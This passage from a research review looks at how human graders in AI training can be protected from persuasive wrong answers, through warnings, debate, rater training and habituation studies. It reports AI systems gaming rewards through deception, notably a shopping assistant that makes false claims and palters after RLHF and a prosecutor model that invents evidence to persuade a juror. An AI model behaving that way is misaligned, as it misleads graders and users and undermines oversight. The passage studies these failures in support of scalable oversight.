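All nine assisted groups saw the warnings, so Jain and colleagues can't say what effect the warnings had. Raters might have deferred to the helper even more without them. The helper was also advising raters about a separate text, whereas a persuasive AI answer contains the argument for its own conclusion. The study is still relevant, because in both cases a grader reads fluent reasoning for a conclusion and must decide whether to trust it.

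The experiment suggests changing what graders see instead of telling them to be more careful. For example, if an AI answer cites sources, graders could read the passages from those sources before the answer's argument, so that they have something to judge the argument against. This wouldn't work for an answer that can't be checked against a source, such as an original proof.

### Hearing the other side

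Some graders have much stronger reasons for suspicion than a general notice gives them. In a setup called consultancy, a judge questions one expert, who argues for the correct answer half the time and for a wrong one the other half. Researchers compare it with debate, in which two experts argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested judges on questions about science fiction stories they couldn't read. Human experts could read the stories and reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The same 19 people served as both judges and experts, so the judges had good reason to know that an expert might be defending a wrong answer. Judges were right 74% of the time with one expert and 84% with two.

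Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated the comparison with AI experts. The judges didn't know whether a consultant was arguing for the correct answer, and were told to trust only quotations that the software had verified. They answered 60% of questions correctly with no expert, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate.

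These judges were still wrong in more than a fifth of consultancies, but the consultant helped them even though it argued for the wrong answer half the time. A very strong warning might have led them to ignore it, and their accuracy would then presumably have stayed near 60%. The verified quotations probably explain much of the gain, because even a consultant defending a wrong answer had to quote the real story to be believed.

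Quotations don't reveal what an expert has left out. Michael and colleagues blamed 52% of the errors in consultancies with human experts on the consultant hiding relevant evidence from the judge. An opponent can supply that evidence. In the Bradley–Terry example, an equally skilled advocate for the correct answer would raise that answer's persuasiveness from 0 to 1.5. The correct answer would then score 3.5 against 2.5 and win 73% of the time, even though the grader gave persuasiveness as much weight as before.

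Khan and colleagues made the experts in both setups more persuasive by having a program pick the most convincing of several candidate arguments, and used another AI as the judge. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made it more accurate because the advocates of correct answers gained more than their opponents did.

Debate doesn't always help. When Michael and colleagues replaced the human experts with GPT-4, debate had no advantage over consultancy. In the DeepMind experiment, one group saw two versions of the helper's output, arguing for opposite verdicts. These raters didn't defer to the helper's mistakes, but they scored only 64.9%, no better than people without help. They had twice as much to read as any other group and may have ignored the helper's output.

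People's existing beliefs may matter too. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after an AI debate than after a consultancy, mainly when they held mainstream views. Among people skeptical of the scientific consensus, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with consultancy. The difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

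The judges gained most from debate when the experts could quote from a text the judges didn't have. A grader who has the same information as the AI but can't follow its reasoning may gain less, since the opposing debater's reasoning could be just as hard to follow.

### Teaching errors or teaching standards

Developers can also train their graders, and personnel psychologists have long studied how to train managers who rate employees. Rater error training teaches managers to avoid common mistakes such as leniency and the halo effect, in which one good quality raises the scores for all the others. Frame-of-reference training teaches shared standards instead. Managers learn what good and poor performance look like, score practice examples, and find out how their scores differ from those of experts.

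In a 1994 meta-analysis, Woehr and Huffcutt found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy more than the other kinds of training they compared. Roch and colleagues updated the evidence in 2012 and also found that frame-of-reference training made ratings more accurate.

The Bradley–Terry example suggests why a list of errors might not be enough. Managers who learn that leniency is a mistake can avoid it by lowering every score, without getting better at judging who deserves a low one. Graders who learn only to distrust confident answers could likewise mark them all down without getting better at spotting the wrong ones.

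Frame-of-reference training for graders could use four answers to the same question: a plain correct one, a polished correct one, a plain wrong one and a polished wrong one. Graders would score all four, then see the right scores and the reasons for them. Rewarding or punishing polish would make their scores less accurate, so they would have to learn to judge correctness separately. In terms of the example, this would train them to lower w and give quality more weight.

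The comparison with managers has limits. Employees may try to impress a manager, but nobody has optimized them against thousands of that manager's past ratings. Training graders also requires examples with known scores, which are harder to produce for harder questions. Graders who learn to judge chemistry answers may not get better at judging legal ones.

Written guidelines could name tricks such as flattery. Across the experiments by Jones and colleagues, AI advisers that flattered people in their first message had about two and a half times the odds of persuading them, after the researchers adjusted for how people had opened the conversation. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. Telling graders to disregard compliments would still be safer than telling them to distrust confident answers, because a compliment is not evidence that the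 answer is correct. But none of the experiments described here tested such a rule.

Practice may matter as much as any warning. When Jain and colleagues ran a third round of experiments with the same pool of raters, people working without help judged 82.7% of sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. Better raters may have been more likely to return, which could explain some of the gain. The quotations that had helped less experienced raters no longer made a significant difference. Adding verdicts and confidence levels to the quotations now made raters significantly less accurate than working alone, although the warnings were meant to prevent this kind of deference. A developer who tests a defense on new graders would therefore need to test it again once those graders have experience.

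## Would the protection last if the AI were trained on protected evaluators' ratings?

Nobody appears to have trained an AI on ratings from warned or inoculated people, so there is no direct answer. In theory, such training could cancel a warning's benefit or add to it, depending mainly on how easily the AI can become more persuasive. When researchers have rewarded models for persuasion or approval, the models have generally made more false claims.

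### A persuader that stays the same

In nearly all experiments on warnings, labels and inoculation, the AI did not change, which gave people an advantage because they could learn its habits. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, Claude's success in steering people toward wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, but its success in steering them toward right answers didn't fall significantly. After people stayed at least 80% confident of a right answer while Claude argued against it, the share of its arguments they accepted dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%.

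In RLHF, the AI changes too. When it is trained on warned graders' ratings, tricks that the graders see through are rewarded less, and whatever still persuades them is rewarded more, so a warning that worked on the old answers may work less well on the new ones. This can happen even if the AI has no motive and no information about the warning.

### What training could do to the two-answer example

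In the earlier example, the correct answer had a quality of 2 and a persuasiveness of 0, and the wrong one had a quality of 1 and a persuasiveness of 1.5. When w, the weight graders give to persuasiveness, fell from 1 to 0.5, the correct answer's chance of winning rose from 38% to 56%.

Suppose training on the warned graders' ratings then doubles the wrong answer's persuasiveness to 3. Its score becomes 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, the same as before the warning, and the correct answer's chance falls back to 38%.

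This calculation assumes that the warning still halves w for the new answers, that neither answer's quality changes, and that the correct answer stays plain. Its most doubtful assumption is that training can double persuasiveness. Training adds persuasiveness as long as that raises the score, whether or not this restores the old 38%, and warned graders reward each unit only half as much. If training on unwarned graders' ratings had already made the AI as persuasive as it could be, training on warned graders' ratings couldn't make it more so. A doubling is more plausible if the earlier training stopped well short of that limit, or if the warning covers only some kinds of persuasion and training increases the others.

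Increasing persuasiveness may also bring a penalty. For example, developers commonly penalize an AI during RLHF for straying too far from its original behavior. Suppose the penalty for each extra unit of persuasiveness is proportional to the level already reached, and training stops when that penalty exceeds the reward for the unit. Halving the reward for persuasiveness then halves the final level, from 1.5 to 0.75.

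| Effect of training on the wrong answer | Its persuasiveness | Correct answer wins with warned graders (w = 0.5) | Correct answer wins with unwarned users (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.5 | 56% | 38% |
| Persuasiveness doubles | 3 | 38% | 12% |
| Persuasiveness halves | 0.75 | 65% | 56% |

The last column matters because most people who use the finished AI will not have had the graders' warning. If training doubles the AI's persuasiveness, the graders lose the benefit of the warning and users are much worse off. If the AI has to give up something else to be more persuasive, protecting the graders also protects the users.

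Training can also raise an answer's score by making it correct. Suppose a given amount of training can add either 1 unit of quality, which all graders reward with 1 point, or 1.5 units of persuasiveness. Unwarned graders give 1.5 points for that persuasiveness, so training favors it, while warned graders give only 0.75, so training favors quality. In this example, the warning changes what training favors whenever persuasiveness is between one and two times as easy to add as quality.

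This suggests that a defense would last best on questions the AI can learn to answer. On questions beyond its ability, training can't make its answers better, so it can raise the score only by making them more persuasive.

### How rewarding persuasion affects accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much more persuasive a reward model can make a chatbot. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked about politics with one of 19 AI models. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would move a person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one predicted to move opinion the most. Unlike RLHF, this method selects among an AI's replies without changing the AI.

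On two Llama models, the selection increased the average change of opinion by 2.32 points, about a third of the starting level of 7.3. If the wrong answer in the example became a third more persuasive, the correct answer's chance with warned graders would fall from 56% to 50%. This is only an illustration because the scales aren't the same, but it suggests that modest selection could remove a good part of a warning's benefit. The gain was much smaller, at 0.63 points, on models that companies had already trained extensively.

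Hackenburg and colleagues checked the models' statements and found that selection for persuasion also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Training the same models to imitate highly persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points but didn't significantly increase persuasiveness.

A larger difference appeared between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version moved opinions 3.50 points further than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI trained the two versions differently but has not published how, so this comparison doesn't show that rewarding approval caused the difference. When the researchers combined the most persuasive models, instructions and training methods, 30.0% of the AI's claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%.

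False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The persuasive models made more claims of every kind, and the UK AI Security Institute suggests that they may run out of reliable facts. If a warning tells graders to look for evidence, they could end up rewarding answers packed with claims, and so increase errors, unless they also check those claims.

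*Machine Bullshit* shows that rewarding an AI for users' immediate satisfaction can lead it to make more false and unsupported claims. An AI shopping assistant had information about whether the cheapest product offered a feature the customer wanted. When the product lacked the feature, the assistant claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% afterward. When the assistant had no information either way, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The probabilities the model assigned to possible answers suggested that its statements had come to depend less on the facts, not that its internal estimates of them had become less accurate.

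Before RLHF, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) hurt customers' purchases about equally. Afterward, paltering did nearly twice as much harm as before, while the harm from unverified claims didn't change significantly. Graders who had learned to catch invented facts would miss paltering. The models were small and the training rewarded satisfaction directly, so other RLHF may have weaker effects.

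### Training against a skeptical listener

Unlike these studies, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared an easily persuaded audience with a resistant one, although the audience was another AI. One language model played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, using a fixed list of evidence. Another played a juror, who gave a probability of convicting after each of three turns. Training rewarded the prosecutor for raising that probability. The juror was either neutral, starting at 50%, or stubborn, starting at 10%.

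After 100 training steps, the prosecutor invented evidence in 73% of trials when trained against the neutral juror and in nearly all trials when trained against the stubborn one. With the stubborn juror, the number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. So a more resistant judge can push training toward more deception. But the stubborn juror differed from a warned grader because it doubted the prosecutor's conclusion from the start, whereas a warning makes people doubt the speaker. A juror who starts at 10% also leaves more room for reward. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, so deception wasn't the only way to succeed.

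Wei and colleagues then tried several ways to keep the prosecutor honest. Defining the unacceptable tactics in its instructions and first training it on honest examples initially reduced those tactics by up to 45%. They soon returned as training for persuasion continued, although models that had learned from a stronger model's examples remained somewhat more honest. Training the prosecutor to recognize invented evidence made it almost perfect at that task but hardly changed how often it used unacceptable tactics.

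Subtracting points from the reward for each such tactic worked better, reducing the tactics by 55 to 72%. The prosecutor still became more persuasive, but only by 26 to 49%. Tactics that distorted the facts were harder to reduce than coercive ones. The true reduction may be smaller, because the same AI assigned the penalties and counted the tactics afterward. Any deception it couldn't recognize would have been neither penalized nor counted.

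In this experiment, changing the reward had a more lasting effect than changing the instructions. That is encouraging for defenses that protect graders, because they change the ratings and therefore the reward. But they have to lower the ratings of false answers in particular, and by a large enough amount. The notice tested by Nahar and colleagues lowered ratings of subtly false answers only a little, so a reward model trained on those ratings would penalize subtle falsehoods only slightly more.

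### Human advisers whose audience has been warned

People have also given more biased advice when their audience learned of their motives. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) studied advisers who gained from misleading the people they advised. Cain gives the details in a dissertation of the same title. The participants were 147 students. Some were estimators, who saw each of six jars of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for guessing its value accurately. The others were advisers, who examined the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, and others when it was too high. In one group, a note in large bold type under the advice told the estimator that the adviser gained from high guesses.

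| Average amount | Adviser gains from accurate guesses | Adviser gains from high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus adviser's own best estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Gap between advice and estimator's guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Error in estimator's guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

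Disclosure raised the advice by $4.00, but the gap between the advice and estimators' guesses grew by only about $2.50, which was not statistically significant. Their guesses became less accurate as a result. Learning the true value of each jar in the last three rounds didn't help them.

One explanation is that advisers expect a warned audience to discount their advice, so they exaggerate more to compensate. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) call this strategic exaggeration in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Another explanation is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Only strategic exaggeration resembles what training might do to an AI, but human advisers guess how their audience will react, while RLHF responds to the ratings that graders actually give. If graders fully discounted exaggeration, it would not raise ratings and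 training would not increase it, so the comparison holds only if graders discount too little.

People may discount too little even when a warning is specific. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the figure came from someone who wanted them to guess too high or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

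One weakness of the coin study was that people tended to underestimate the value of the jars, so someone who distrusted an inflated suggestion could end up further from the truth. Cain and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 261 people and the sale prices of four local houses, in which the advisers' own estimates were more accurate. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested $236,137 on average when this incentive was not disclosed and $255,394 when it was. This time, estimators discounted the advice significantly more after the disclosure, and the discounting tended to improve their guesses.

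A direct replication of the house-price experiment also found that disclosure made the advice more biased. It found little or no sign that estimators' guesses became less accurate, but in the combined results of both experiments, estimators earned less with disclosure than without. Medical Xpress (2014) reports a similar effect on advice among 97 pairs of people who estimated the number of filled dots on a grid. The evidence that disclosure makes advisers exaggerate is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes the people they advise less accurate.

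Other experiments found that disclosure made advice less biased. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) describe studies in which disclosure helped when advisers could gain or lose a reputation, when clients could punish them, or when a professional norm told them to put clients first. They doubt that these results apply widely, because the experiments made it unusually clear when an adviser was lying. Cain co-wrote the original study and so has a stake in this dispute, but the criticism is useful for grading because it suggests that disclosure works best when people can check the advice and penalize false claims. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars to study advisers concerned about their reputations, and concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete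 for clients.

### Seeing the same warning on every answer

A warning can also lose its effect through habituation, as people get used to it, even if the AI never changes. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) studied this with computer security warnings, using brain scans, eye tracking and a field experiment. Over three weeks, people became substantially less likely to heed the warnings. When the warnings changed their appearance, compliance fell much more slowly and was still high at the end. In a related experiment, attention dropped sharply over a five-day working week and recovered only partly between days.

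Graders may habituate to a general notice above every AI answer faster than computer users habituate to security warnings. A security warning appears when the software detects a particular risk, but a general notice doesn't show which answers are wrong, so graders lose little information by ignoring it. Varying its color or wording might keep them looking at it, but wouldn't necessarily make their judgments more accurate. A reminder to check something new would at least give them a reason to read it.

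Habituation would also affect the training data. Suppose half of the comparisons in the two-answer example come from graders who still heed the warning and half from graders who have stopped. The first group chooses the correct answer 56% of the time and the second 38%, which averages 47%, so the reward model would score the wrong answer slightly higher. If training had meanwhile doubled the wrong answer's persuasiveness, graders who had stopped heeding the warning would choose the correct answer only 12% of the time, compared with 38% before anyone was warned.

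The experiments on warnings and AI provide little evidence about how quickly this might happen. In the study by Nahar and colleagues, for example, people saw only 18 answers with the notice above them. No one has tested whether a warning would still improve ratings after a month of grading, or whether changing its appearance would help.
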